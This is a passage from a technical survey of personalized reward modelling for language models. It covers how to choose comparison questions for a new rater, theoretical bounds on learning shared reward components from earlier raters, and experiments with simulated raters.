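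where the maximum is over all w in the ellipsoid. The radius ζ is the same for every candidate, so ranking pairs only requires √(dᵀH⁻¹d).

If developers could create any difference vector of length one, the best choice would be the eigenvector ν of H⁻¹ with the largest eigenvalue, which points along the longest axis of the ellipsoid. To produce this difference, Shenfeld and colleagues propose steering a language model towards one response with component scores ν/2 and another with scores −ν/2.

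In the running example, the ridge estimate (0.69, −0.11) gives

H = [1.45, 0.23; 0.23, 1.48] and H⁻¹ = [0.71, −0.11; −0.11, 0.69],

with semicolons between rows. The largest eigenvalue of H⁻¹ is 0.81, in the direction (0.73, −0.69). PReF would therefore ask for one brief, casual response and one long, formal one. The table compares a pair of this kind with repeats of the three earlier questions.

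| Difference vector | dᵀH⁻¹d | p(1 − p) | Approximate information gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1), new | 1.62 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| (1, 1), asked before | 1.18 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| (1, 0), asked before | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| (0, −1), asked before | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.11 |

The new pair ranks first on both measures. A rater with weights (2, −1) would choose the brief, casual response 95% of the time, and the estimate would then move to (0.88, −0.30). If developers repeated the question (1, 1) instead, the same rater would most likely choose the briefer, more formal response. The estimate would move to (0.87, 0.06), which has the wrong sign for formality.

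Any rule that relies on the current estimate can also overestimate how uncertain a choice is. The penalty keeps the estimated weights small, so the model gives this choice a probability of 69% rather than 95%. The error is worse for larger contrasts. Under the estimated weights, a difference of (3, −3) has a predicted reward difference of 2.4, which makes it seem close to the ideal length. Under the weights (2, −1), the reward difference is 9 and the answer is almost certain. Information gain reduces this problem by averaging over plausible weights.

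PReF's score leaves out p(1 − p), so it measures how uncertain the predicted reward difference is, not how much the answer would reveal. The limit on the length of d keeps these two quantities from differing too much when the weights are moderate. But under this limit, if developers rescale or mix the components, the longest axis of the ellipsoid corresponds to a different kind of response pair, even though the model's predictions don't change. If they score a fixed pool of pairs instead, rescaling or mixing the components changes dᵀH⁻¹d only through the ridge penalty.

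### The gap between PReF's proof and its practice

Shenfeld and colleagues start from a confidence set whose radius grows roughly in proportion to K, the number of components. Their simplified ellipsoid needs a radius of order e^K K log(t/δ), where t is the number of rounds and 1 − δ is the confidence level. The factor e^K is about 400 for six components and about 8 × 10¹³ for 32.

The proof in their appendix seems to give an even weaker result, because its exponent contains the original radius, which grows with log(t/δ). If the proof is taken literally, the guaranteed radius grows as a power of the number of questions, so the region can widen as the rater answers more.

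None of this affects which pair PReF selects, because ζ cancels. Shenfeld and colleagues make this point and suspect that a better analysis would tighten the bound. But their lemmas don't show that the chosen questions need fewer answers than random ones, so the case for that is empirical.

### How many answers selection saves

Shenfeld and colleagues report that PReF needed 15 chosen comparisons to reach an accuracy that took more than 40 random ones, about 2.7 times as many. A language model simulated the raters' answers. The simulated datasets have fixed response pairs, and the printed algorithm picks the prompt and pair with the highest score, so the result probably reflects selecting pairs from a pool, not generating them along ν. PReF's study with volunteers can't confirm the reduction because all the volunteers answered chosen comparisons.

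Random selection is also a weak baseline. PReF's choice depends on the rater's answers only through ŵ and the resulting values of p(1 − p), which are all close to 0.25 while the weights are small. If we set every p to one half in the running example, the least-known direction is (0.71, −0.71), close to the (0.73, −0.69) computed from the actual answers. Developers could have planned this fourth question before the rater answered anything. A fixed questionnaire designed to cover all directions evenly might therefore achieve much of the reduction in comparisons, and testing PReF against one would show how much adapting to the individual adds.

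Earlier results suggest that choosing pairs deliberately has the largest advantage over random selection when there are few answers. In *Accelerated Experimental Design for Pairwise Comparisons* (2019), D-optimal selection beat random selection on several datasets with real comparisons. On one dataset with only ten features, it was better only with fewer than 100 comparisons. A new rater gives five to fifty answers, which is well within that range.

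*Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) compared chosen pairs with random pairs in a trial with 960 paid participants. Its method, UserAlign, looks for the best response to a single prompt in a pool of 20 texts or 40 images. It pairs the response that is best under the current weights with the one that could beat it by the widest margin under some other plausible weights. Like the polyhedral method, it treats every answer as error-free, which lets it discard implausible weights much faster.

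Half of the participants played a described persona, and the others followed their own taste. The table shows the percentage of cases in which participants preferred the final selection to the generative model's default response.

| Task and number of questions | Persona, random pairs | Persona, chosen pairs | Own taste, random pairs | Own taste, chosen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food, 5 | 71.7 | 82.5 | 73.3 | 79.2 |
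| Food, 10 | 78.3 | 89.2 | 76.7 | 85.8 |
| Images, 10 | 75.6 | 81.7 | 78.3 | 79.8 |
| Images, 20 | 81.5 | 90.0 | 79.2 | 82.4 |

Chosen pairs did better in all eight comparisons. But for people following their own taste, the advantage was only 1.5 to 9.1 points, and each difference has a standard error of about 5 points, so none of these four results is conclusive alone. The results for fewer and more questions also come from the same participants, so they are not fully independent. Finding one good response is also easier than estimating weights that must predict choices on other prompts, and UserAlign uses general-purpose text and image features rather than components learned from earlier raters.

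*Learned question policies.* Developers can also train a language model to ask the questions, using reinforcement learning with a reward at the end of the conversation. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares such a policy with CAPE, the paper's own Bayesian method. CAPE learns from earlier users how preferences correlate, then chooses questions by information gain or by how uncertain each answer is. The questions are directly about criteria such as conversational tone, which makes them more informative than comparisons. All users were simulated, and each answered five questions.

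Scores run from 0 for a response written without any knowledge of the user to 100 for one written with the user's full profile. Averaged over four domains, CAPE scored 80.8 and the trained policy 68.5. Assuming that every user had the population's average preferences, without asking any questions, scored 75.5. The policy had mostly learned to follow a fixed script, and on mathematics problems it asked every user the same questions. Bose and colleagues attribute this to the sparse reward, which doesn't show which of the policy's questions were useful.

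Choosing questions adaptively improved CAPE's score only slightly. After five questions, adaptive selection had closed 24% of the gap between the population average and the full profile, and random selection had closed 21%. Adaptive selection therefore needed about one fewer question to reach the same score. Without the learned correlations between preferences, the score stayed close to the population average however many questions CAPE asked.

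The prior from earlier raters can also guide which comparisons to ask for. With a ridge penalty, all directions are equally uncertain at the start, which is why PReF's first question is random. With the earlier prior, in which the weights on brevity and formality have variances of 1 and a correlation of −0.5, the variance of w · d is 3 for d = (1, −1) and 1 for d = (1, 1). Raters differ most in whether they want brief, casual responses or long, formal ones, so the first question should ask them to choose between those two.

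*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) reports little or no benefit from active selection in online DPO, which trains a language model directly on comparisons of its own responses. The experiments used models of up to seven billion parameters and only one selection strategy. In this kind of general training, fresh pairs are plentiful and random questions already cover a wide range of cases, so the result doesn't contradict a saving on one person's first 15 answers. It is still a reason to measure the saving against random pairs in each new setting.

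### Missing pairs, hard questions and wrong components

PReF's calculation treats any difference vector of length one as available, but there may be no pair of real responses with that difference. With six components, the generator has to match six target scores in each response while keeping both responses sensible answers to the same prompt. Some combinations of scores are rare, since a response can't easily be both very short and very thorough. If the generator misses its target, developers can still fit the weights correctly by using the two responses' actual component scores, but they will learn less from the rater's choice than planned. Choosing from a large pool of existing responses has a similar problem, because the pool may lack the rare pairs that would separate two correlated components.

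A pair that looks informative can also be hard to judge. In the Bradley–Terry model, the chance of an unexpected answer depends only on the reward difference. But even at the same reward difference, people find it harder to compare two long texts that differ in six respects than two that differ only in length. Raters may then answer carelessly or judge by whatever they notice first. Information gain accounts for this indecision only as far as the choice model describes it. Bıyık and colleagues suggest adding a penalty that is lower when one component differs much more than all the others. By this measure, (1, 0) is an easier question than (1, −1), the pair that PreF's rule selects in the running example. The penalty only makes sense for components that people can recognize, because mixing the components by a matrix R changes which pairs count as easy even though the texts stay the same.

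Wrong components are harder to detect. Suppose a rater cares only about factual accuracy, which no component measures, and the long, formal responses happen to be more accurate. The rater will keep choosing them, and the model will assign a positive weight to formality. More questions along the same direction will reinforce this estimate. A question designed to separate brevity from formality won't help, because the rater cares about neither.

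The Hessian measures uncertainty on the assumption that the model is right, so it can't reveal that the model is wrong. It can even be most misleading for the raters whom the components describe worst. If a rater's choices look random with respect to the components, the estimated weights stay near zero and every p(1 − p) stays near its maximum of 0.25. The Hessian then grows fastest, so the ellipsoid shrinks fastest. The small ellipsoid around near-zero weights suggests that the rater has no strong preferences, but the rater may have strong preferences about something the components don't measure.

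Developers can detect this by reserving some randomly chosen pairs and checking whether the fitted weights predict the rater's answers better than the population reward does. Selection reduces the number of questions a rater needs to answer, but the reserved pairs add some back. Even five test answers from a budget of 15 questions are too few to judge the fit for one rater reliably, so the check works mainly across many raters.

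## How many earlier raters a transferable set of components needs

If the components miss something a new rater cares about, no choice of questions can make up for it. Whether they miss it depends on how many earlier raters there were, how many comparisons each one made and how much their tastes differed. Statistical theory gives partial answers, mostly from work on few-shot learning, where a model trained on many tasks (here, raters) has to learn a new one from little data.

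In LoRe, the components are linear functions of a response's embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers. Let D be the length of the embedding, T the number of seen raters, n the number of comparisons from each of them, and m the number from the new rater. Developers would have to estimate D coefficients for the new rater without shared components, but only K weights if they knew the components perfectly. The theory concerns how large T and n must be for learned components to do nearly as well as perfectly known ones.

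### Two sources of error

The clearest results are for an easier problem in which raters give numerical scores instead of choices. Rater u's score for a response with embedding x is β_u · x plus random noise, where β_u has D entries. If the raters share K components, then β_u = Bw_u for every rater, where B is a D × K matrix whose columns have length one and are perpendicular to each other. Developers learn B from the seen raters, then keep it fixed and estimate the new rater's K weights by least squares.

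Two groups analysed this procedure in early 2020. Tripuraneni, Jin and Jordan (2020), in *Provable Meta-Learning of Linear Representations*, show that the new rater's average squared prediction error is at most about

DK²/(nT) + K/m,

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Du, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, average over new raters whose weights favour no particular direction, and obtain a bound proportional to

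s² [DK log(κn)/(cnT) + (K + log(1/δ))/m].

Here s² is the variance of the noise and 1 − δ is the confidence level. The number κ is the ratio of the embeddings' largest variance in any direction to their smallest, and c measures how well the seen raters' embeddings cover the new rater's. Fitting the new rater alone would give an error of about D/m.

Both bounds have one term for learning the shared directions and another for fitting the new rater's weights. The first term comes from counting parameters. In least squares, the average error is roughly the noise variance times the number of fitted parameters, divided by the number of observations. Specifying K directions in D dimensions takes about DK numbers, and the seen raters' weights take another KT. With nT scores, the average error on the seen raters is therefore about

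(DK + KT)/(nT) = DK/(nT) + K/n.

The K/n part is no larger than K/m if each seen rater gives at least as many scores as the new one.

Errors in B carry over to the new rater's estimate. If the learned directions are slightly tilted, part of the new rater's β lies outside their span, and no choice of weights can reproduce it. The squared length of that part adds to K/m.

The first bound has an extra factor of K because errors on the seen raters reveal a tilt only in directions those raters use. If their weight vectors have length one and are spread evenly over the K directions, each direction accounts for 1/K of the total squared weight. Losing one direction then hurts predictions for the average seen rater only 1/K as much as it does for a new rater whose weight lies entirely in that direction. A guarantee for any fixed new rater must cover this worst case. When Du and colleagues drop the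 averaging over new raters, the first term of their bound also grows by a factor of K, and they need a further term proportional to K²/(cn).

Tripuraneni and colleagues also prove that no method can always reduce the squared error in the learned directions below the order of DK/(nT). A better algorithm could therefore improve the result by at most a factor that depends on K and on how evenly the raters' tastes are spread.

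### The scale for an embedding of 4,096 numbers

With D = 4,096, K = 8 and m = 20 scores from a new rater, perfect components would give an error of about K/m = 0.4, in units of the noise variance. Fitting the new rater's weights from those scores alone would give an error of about D/m = 205, which is useless. Reducing the first term, the error from imperfect components, to 0.4 takes about Dm = 82,000 scores from earlier raters if the new rater is drawn at random, and about DKm = 655,000 if the guarantee has to hold for any new rater.

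| Seen raters | Scores from each | DK/(nT) | DK²/(nT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100 | 8.2 | 66 |
| 1,500 | 6 | 3.6 | 29 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.33 | 2.6 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.03 | 0.26 |

The first row is roughly the size of the usable part of Reddit TL;DR, and the second is roughly the size of PRISM with one judgement per conversation. By this count, neither is nearly large enough to learn eight directions from scratch in a 4,096-dimensional embedding.

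The figures are only orders of magnitude, and real embeddings may need far less data. The requirements depend on the number of directions in which embeddings vary, so if nearly all the variation lies in 200 directions, they fall by a factor of 20. Barreto and colleagues train the whole language model, not just a linear map on a fixed embedding, which could require much more data. For nonlinear components, Du and colleagues replace DK with a measure of how flexible the whole class of possible components is, but nobody knows a useful value of this measure for a network with two billion parameters.

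The theorem for random new raters also requires n to be well above D, so every seen rater would have to give more than 4,096 scores. With that much data, developers could nearly fit each seen rater separately.

Tripuraneni and colleagues show that so many scores per rater aren't always necessary. Their estimator takes the average of y²xxᵀ over all scores y and keeps its K leading eigenvectors. If the embeddings follow a standard normal distribution and the noise has variance 1, the expected value of this average is

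2Γ + (1 + tr Γ) I,

where Γ is the average of β_uβ_uᵀ over the scores and tr Γ is the sum of its diagonal entries. The second part is the same in every direction, so the leading eigenvectors are the directions that raters care about. A constant number of scores per rater is enough if there are about DK raters, or 33,000 in this example, up to logarithmic factors. That is too few scores to estimate any one seen rater's weights. The components can therefore be learnable even when none of the individual seen raters are.

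### Seen raters who are too much alike

A large dataset doesn't help if all the seen raters want the same thing. Suppose brevity b and formality f are the two true components, they vary independently, and every seen rater has the weights (2, −1). All their choices then depend only on 2b − f. Training can recover this function, but any second component fits the data equally well. A new rater with weights (1, 2) wants b + 2f, which is uncorrelated with 2b − f. The model can't predict this rater's choices better than chance, no matter how many questions the rater answers, unless the arbitrary second component happens to depend on formality or brevity.

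If the seen raters differ slightly, with half at (2.04, −0.91) and half at (1.96, −1.09), the average squared weight is 5 along the direction (2, −1) but only 0.01 along the perpendicular direction (1, 2). If raters with weights of the same length were spread evenly, both values would be 2.5. Learning the second direction equally well therefore takes about 250 times as much data as it would with evenly spread raters.

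These average squared weights are the eigenvalues of the matrix (1/T) Σ_u w_u w_uᵀ, and the smallest one, ν, measures how diverse the seen raters are. For weights of length one, ν is at most 1/K. Du and colleagues assume that the largest and smallest eigenvalues are within a constant factor of each other, so no direction can dominate. A strong consensus among raters violates this assumption because the consensus is a dominant direction. Eldagla and colleagues found that individual weights added nothing measurable in Community Alignment, which suggests that some real populations may have such a consensus.

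Low diversity among the seen raters does less harm if new raters come from the same population. Few new raters will then care about a direction that the seen raters hardly used, so the components fit the average new rater about as well as the average seen rater. The harm falls on unusual raters, who would have benefited most from personal weights. The components can therefore do well in a test on randomly chosen new raters and still fail for a minority.

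### From scores to choices

In a comparison, x becomes the difference between the embeddings of two responses, and the rater gives one bit instead of a number. Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, cover this case as an application of a more general theory. They assume that choices follow a logistic model with β_u = Bw_u, that the weights are bounded, and that all raters judge inputs from the same distribution. The new rater's expected log loss then exceeds the best possible by at most about

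(1/ν) [√(DK²/(nT)) + √(K/n)] + √(K/m),

again without constants and logarithmic factors. As with scores, the proof requires n to be at least of order D.

The term √(K/n) doesn't depend on T, so adding raters doesn't reduce it. Developers can lower it only by collecting more comparisons from each seen rater. With ν = 1/K, reducing it to √(K/m) for m = 20 takes K²m = 1,280 comparisons per seen rater. The next table shows the total number of judgements from seen raters needed to reduce the term for learning the directions to the size of the new rater's own term.

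| Judgements | New rater | Total from seen raters |
|---|---|---|
| scores | random | 82,000 |
| scores | any | 655,000 |
| choices | any | 42 million |

Most of the jump in the last row probably comes from the method of proof. The proof for choices bounds the loss of all possible models at once, which tends to produce square-root terms. At m = 20, √(K/m) is 0.63, nearly as large as the 0.69 log loss of a model that gives every response even odds. The large-sample approximation for fitting known components gives an excess loss of only about K/(2m), or 0.2. The bound shows which quantities matter, but developers can't use it to decide how much data to buy.

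Choices lose some information that scores contain. The estimator based on y²xxᵀ fails with choices because y² is always 1 when y is coded as 1 or −1. The average then depends only on which pairs the raters saw, not on what they chose.

Work on RLHF with several raters makes different assumptions about what the raters share. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe two earlier analyses in *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF*. *Provable Multi-Party Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Human Feedback* (Zhong and colleagues, 2024) assumes a shared linear representation with a separate weight vector for each person. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) allows the shared representation to be nonlinear. Barreto and colleagues point out that the second method learns the weights of everyone it serves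 at once, so it has no separate step for a person who arrives later.

PAL's theorem does treat a newcomer, provided that the newcomer is a mixture of the learned prototypes.

Liu and colleagues replace the weighted sum with a smooth function of a large parameter matrix. Each rater's matrix is a common pretrained matrix plus a product BW_u, where all raters share the tall, narrow matrix B and W_u is specific to rater u. This is a version of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a standard way of fine-tuning large models by training few parameters. They report that sharing B takes less data than adapting separately to each rater, and that the resulting language-model policies are near-optimal up to a bias that depends on how much raters differ.

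The analysis covers only raters who are present in training, and W_u is much larger than a weight vector. If B has eight columns and the parameter matrix has 4,096 columns, W_u contains 32,768 numbers. Sharing B saves data when every rater contributes to training, but 20 comparisons still aren't enough to estimate W_u for a new rater.

### A bound that depends on the number of raters

Barreto and colleagues make no assumption about the form of the reward. They treat the seen raters as random draws from a population and bound the gap between a model's average loss on the training data, L_S, and its expected loss on the whole population, L_D. They cap the loss and scale it to lie between 0 and 1. For a single fixed model, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

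|L_D − L_S| ≤ (1/(3T)) [g + √(g² + 18gT(V_w/n + V_b))], with g = ln(2/δ).

V_w is the variance of the loss across a single rater's comparisons, averaged over raters. V_b is the variance across raters of each rater's average loss.

Comparisons by the same rater aren't independent, so the proof treats each rater's average loss as one observation. This gives T independent observations, each with variance V_w/n + V_b. Bernstein's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded random quantities is likely to differ from its expected value, then gives a quadratic equation for the gap, and the bound is its larger solution.

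As the number of comparisons per rater, n, grows, V_w/n approaches zero, but V_b, the variance of raters' average losses, stays the same. Suppose those averages have a standard deviation of 0.1, so V_b = 0.01. At 95% confidence, g = ln 40, or about 3.69. Even with unlimited comparisons from each rater, the bound then can't fall below 0.042 for 100 raters or 0.010 for 1,000.

Because this is an upper bound, the true gap can be smaller than these floors, but some uncertainty remains when the raters are fixed. Even if developers measure each rater's loss perfectly, the average over 100 raters has a standard deviation of 0.1/√100 = 0.01. An ordinary 95% interval would extend about 0.02 either way, roughly half the floor of 0.042.

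The bound also assumes that developers chose the model before seeing the data. For a model selected by training, Barreto and colleagues replace g with ln(2C/δ) and double the result, where C is the number of models needed to approximate every model that training could have selected. For typical models, ln C grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. A linear map from 4,096 numbers to eight components has 32,768 parameters. If ln C were that large, the bound would exceed 1, the largest possible loss, with fewer than about 44,000 raters. The floors of 0.042 and 0.010 are therefore accuracy limits only for evaluating a finished model.

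The bounds for linear components have no such floor, because DK/(nT) falls to zero as n grows with T fixed. The results are consistent because Du and colleagues assume that the seen raters cover every direction, whereas random sampling may leave some out. Suppose only one person in 100 cares about whether a response cites its sources. The chance that a random sample includes no such person is 37% with 100 raters, 5% with 300, and below 0.01% with 1,000. If the sample misses these people, no number of comparisons from the other raters can reveal the component.

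Du and colleagues cite a general result from Maurer and colleagues (2016). If one assumes only that the T tasks are random draws from a population, then in some cases the error can't shrink faster than 1/√T, however much data each task provides.

### Dividing a labelling budget

For a given number of comparisons, the bound for a fixed model is smallest when each comparison comes from a different rater, and Barreto and colleagues suggest using this to guide data collection. With 10,000 comparisons, V_w = 0.05 and V_b = 0.01, the bound changes as follows.

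| Raters | Comparisons from each | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.043 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.012 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.007 |

With only one comparison per rater, the unpenalized joint likelihood can't distinguish good components from bad ones. Each seen rater has a separate weight vector, so almost any component can explain the rater's single answer perfectly, with a positive weight for some raters and a negative one for others. The same problem occurs for any number of comparisons n up to the number of components K, because a rater's K weights can then usually reproduce all n answers.

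A hierarchical model avoids fitting each rater separately, but it still needs more than one answer from each. With a single answer per rater, developers learn only how often the population prefers each response. If half of all raters like formality and the other half dislike it equally strongly, that frequency is 50% for every pair that differs only in formality, the same as if nobody cared about formality.

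Two answers from the same rater provide what is missing. Code each choice as 1 or −1. When preferences are weak, the expected product of a rater's answers to comparisons x₁ and x₂ is about

¼ x₁ᵀΓx₂,

where Γ is the average of β_uβ_uᵀ over raters. Raters who choose the formal response once tend to do so again, even if the population is evenly split. Averaging such products over many raters gives an estimate of Γ, and its leading eigenvectors give the shared directions.

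If each rater answers n comparisons, a total of N comparisons gives N(n − 1)/2 pairs of answers by the same rater. For N = 10,000, that is no pairs with one answer per rater, 5,000 with two, 45,000 with ten and 495,000 with a hundred. More answers from the same people are therefore valuable for learning how people differ while each rater's weights are still very uncertain. The advantage fades once a rater's weights are reasonably well known. If tastes have a variance of 1 per component and each answer adds 0.2 to the Fisher information on each weight, 20 answers reduce the error variance of a weight from 1 to 0.2. After that, new raters probably add more than further answers from the same ones.

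Using the bound for new raters leads to a similar compromise. Barreto and colleagues extend the bound to adaptive models by treating adaptation as part of the model. For each rater, the model first fits weights to a sample of that rater's comparisons, then makes the prediction on which the loss is measured. Each seen rater must therefore supply a full adaptation set and at least one more comparison. The next table uses the same budget and variances, with 30 comparisons per rater reserved for adaptation.

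| Raters | Comparisons from each | Comparisons that count towards the loss | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 70 | 0.043 |
| 250 | 40 | 10 | 0.027 |
| 322 | 31 | 1 | 0.041 |

The middle division is now the best of these. A compromise is needed because each additional rater uses up 30 comparisons before contributing anything to the measured loss. This reason holds whatever variances are assumed, although the exact figures depend on them. Developers should favour more raters over very long individual records, but only once each rater has answered enough questions to show a personal pattern.

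### Unknown K, new prompts and unusual raters

The bounds for K shared directions assume that developers know the true K. If they set K too low, the model omits at least one direction that raters use. If they set it too high, noise determines the extra directions, and developers have more weights to estimate for the new rater.

Du and colleagues also analyse a model without a fixed K, in which a penalty limits the size of the components and weights. Their analysis then depends on an effective number of directions, which is the square of the sum of the singular values of the matrix of all β_u, divided by the sum of their squares. Eight equal singular values give 8²/8 = 8. One singular value of 10 and seven of 1 give 17²/107, or about 2.7, so a strong consensus with several minor disagreements counts as fewer than three directions. This removes the need to choose K exactly, but the proof assumes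 that new raters' tastes vary in the same way as those of the earlier raters.

The new rater may also see different prompts from the earlier raters. The bound by Du and colleagues includes a constant c, the largest number such that the earlier raters' inputs have at least c times the variance of the new rater's in every direction. If the variance in formality is four times as large in the new rater's comparisons as it was in training, c is at most ¼, and the error from learning the directions can be four times as large. If the training pairs never differed in formality, c is zero and the bound gives no guarantee. Their results for nonlinear components, and both analyses by Tripuraneni and colleagues, assume that all raters' inputs come from the same distribution.

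Active query selection strains this assumption because it selects pairs with unusual combinations of component scores. If such combinations were also rare in training, the component scores may be inaccurate for the pairs the new rater sees.

If a new rater's tastes lie outside the span of the components, some error remains even when B is exactly right. Tripuraneni and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the new rater's true reward has the same form as everyone else's. If that assumption fails and inputs vary equally in all directions, an error of q remains however many questions the rater answers, where q is the squared length of the part of β outside the span. Fitting all D coefficients would remove this error but introduce another of about D/m after m answers. For q = 0.25, noise variance 1 and D = 4,096, the full fit becomes better only after more than 16,000 answers. A new rater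 with 50 answers has to accept the error or wait for developers to train better components.

These theorems also measure the benefit of shared components against fitting the new rater from scratch, which is a very weak baseline at 20 answers, with an error of 205 in the example above. The population reward is a much stronger baseline. It needs no answers from the new rater, and its squared error is the squared distance between that rater's weights and the population's. With K = 8, m = 20 and noise variance 1, an unpenalized fit of the personal weights has a squared error of about 0.4 even when the components are perfect. The population reward is therefore more accurate for any rater whose weights are within about 0.63 of the population's, however many earlier raters were used to train the components.

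## Tests on simulated raters

Only experiments can show how far new raters differ from the population and how many answers it takes to measure that difference. Many use simulated raters, which are formulas, reward models or language models that stand in for people.

### Building a held-out test

A test of adaptation needs both new raters and new prompts. Shenfeld and colleagues divide their data in both ways, which gives four parts.

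| | Training prompts | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Seen raters | training set | validation set |
| Unseen raters | adaptation set | test set |

Researchers learn the reward components from the training set, fit each unseen rater's weights to the adaptation set, and measure accuracy on the test set. The test prompts have to be new because the components can otherwise score well by memorizing which responses usually win.

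Eldagla and colleagues hold out whole prompts, with every response to them. If they held out only some of the pairs for each prompt, the same responses would appear in both training and testing. A trained model could then memorize which responses win, while an untrained baseline would gain nothing.

Unseen raters must also have tastes that differ from those of every seen rater. Barreto and colleagues point out that the published test of VPL used the same four raters in training and evaluation. When they repeated the test as closely as they could, their own reward-feature model scored 61.6% and VPL scored 61.5%. These scores show that both methods can recognize a familiar rater about equally well, but they don't measure how either would do with an unfamiliar one.

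The choice of responses can also spoil a test. If a language model tailors a response to each simulated rater, and each rater only judges pairs that include their own, then a single reward for all raters can predict every choice by detecting the tailored response, without learning anything about individual tastes. Eldagla and colleagues avoid this by having all raters judge the same pool of responses.

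Researchers can then score the held-out choices with four different rewards:

- the population reward
- the reward fitted to another rater, chosen at random
- the reward fitted to the rater's own comparisons
- the true reward, which is known only in simulations.

The gap between the rater's own fitted reward and the true one measures the accuracy lost in estimation. If the rater's own fitted reward does better than another rater's, the fit has captured something individual, but this is an easier test than beating the population reward. Suppose a single weight varies between raters with variance τ², and each fitted weight has error variance e. The expected squared error is then e for the rater's own fitted weight, τ² for the population mean and 2τ² + e for another rater's fitted weight. With τ² = 1 and e = 2, these errors are 2, 1 and 4, so the rater's own fitted weight is more accurate than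 another rater's but less accurate than the population mean.

### What simulated raters assume

Real datasets rarely have enough comparisons per person for such a test. In a simulation, researchers can have every rater judge the same pairs, control how much the raters disagree, and compare each estimate with the rater's true weights. Barreto and colleagues used synthetic raters so they could vary both the number of raters and their disagreement, and tested their model on 500 unseen raters with about 100 choices each.

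These simulations favour the methods they test. The raters simulated by Barreto and colleagues and by Bose and colleagues score responses by a weighted sum of hidden features, so the linear assumption holds by construction. Eldagla and colleagues' raters fit the model even better, because their true rewards are linear in the same embedding the model uses. All these raters also answer without error, whereas real people get tired and contradict themselves.

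Researchers often leave out close decisions as well. Bose and colleagues show each rater the responses it scores highest and lowest. Eldagla and colleagues discard any pair that the rater scores too similarly. In real use, many pairs contain responses of similar quality, and choices between them are harder to predict.

### Raters who like or dislike 13 features

Barreto and colleagues define their simulated raters by 13 features that a program can compute. Some are simple, such as the response's length or share of vowels, while others depend on meaning, such as the share of words that are synonyms or antonyms of words in the prompt. By default, each rater liked each feature with probability 0.7 and disliked it otherwise, and 60 seen raters labelled pairs from UltraFeedback. The model received only the raters' choices, not the features.

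The table shows accuracy on the 500 unseen raters.

| Model | Comparisons from the new rater | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Population reward | none | 62.6% |
| Rater-blind model with a refitted last layer | 10 | 62.9% |
| Small network trained together with the weights | 10 | 55.4% |
| Small network trained together with the weights | 100 | 57.1% |
| Reward-feature model, 32 components | 1 | 54.8% |
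| Reward-feature model, 32 components | 5 | 58.9% |
| Reward-feature model, 32 components | 10 | 70.5% |
| Reward-feature model, 32 components | 30 | 76.6% |
| Reward-feature model, 32 components | 90 | 79.0% |

The population reward is a fair baseline because no single reward could do much better. If the 13 features varied independently and by equal amounts, a reward with positive weights on all of them would predict about 64% of choices. The eight-point advantage after ten comparisons must therefore come from learning about individual raters.

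With five comparisons, however, the adapted model is almost four points less accurate than the population reward. Its accuracy after one comparison is 54.8%, which suggests that the fit doesn't start from the seen raters' average weights, since those would give roughly the accuracy of the population reward.

Barreto and colleagues consider 30 comparisons enough to adapt well, and another 60 add only 2.4 points. But the result for 30 is less certain than the others. Its 99% interval over five runs extends 7.9 points either way, compared with 1.8 points for ten comparisons.

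The small network in the table follows the 2024 method of Park, Liu and colleagues. It did worse than the population reward even with 100 comparisons per rater, probably because it had too many parameters to learn.

Accuracy on unseen raters rose as Barreto and colleagues increased the number of seen raters from 20 to 100. They also tested seen and unseen raters drawn from different populations. The unseen raters always liked each feature with probability 0.65, while the probability for seen raters varied. The mismatch reduced the accuracy of both models, but the population reward's accuracy fell much more. This is expected because a new rater's answers can correct a misleading average, and the population reward doesn't use those answers.

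### Language models prompted with ten choices

Developers could avoid reward weights by putting a rater's past choices in a language model's prompt and asking it to predict the next one. Barreto and colleagues tried this with Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, two models from 2024. Each prompt contained ten of the rater's choices and a new pair of responses. The researchers presented each new pair in both orders and averaged the results, so that a bias toward the first response couldn't affect the score. Both models scored at about chance, while the reward-feature model reached 70.5% from the same number of choices.

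They suggest that the language models ignored the ten choices and relied on their own judgments of quality, which have little to do with features such as the share of vowels. To check this, they created a rater who always picks the response that GPT-4 scored as more helpful. Gemini 1.5 Pro predicted 63.4% of this rater's choices without any examples and 62.0% with ten, and GPT-4o predicted 63.9% with ten. The test set has 985 pairs, so each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The models did better than chance, but the examples made no measurable difference.

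The wording of the prompt may have contributed. It tells the model to judge the quality of the responses impartially and as objectively as possible. It presents the past choices as examples to help with understanding the task, without stating that they come from one person whose taste the model should predict. These instructions gave the model little reason to adapt to the rater. Since 2024, much stronger models have also replaced the two tested here, so the experiment can't show how well a 2026 model would infer preferences from a better prompt.

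### Choosing the best of 40 responses

A reward model is useful only if it helps produce responses that the rater likes. The simplest way to use one is best-of-n selection, in which a language model writes n responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Barreto and colleagues generated 40 responses to each test prompt with two versions of Gemma 2, a family of open language models. They selected one response with the population reward and one with the adapted reward, then compared the two using the simulated rater's true score. The adapted reward used 30 comparisons per rater.

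The adapted reward won more often than the population reward for every n, and its share of wins grew with n. This happened even though the 40 responses came from different language models than the training data.

A rough calculation shows why the advantage should grow. If scores are approximately normal, a reward that predicts 63% of choices has a correlation of 0.39 with the true score, and one that predicts 77% has a correlation of 0.74. The expected true score of the selected response is this correlation times the expected maximum of n normal values, which increases with n.

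| Responses to choose from | Population reward | Adapted reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| 40 | 0.83 | 1.60 |

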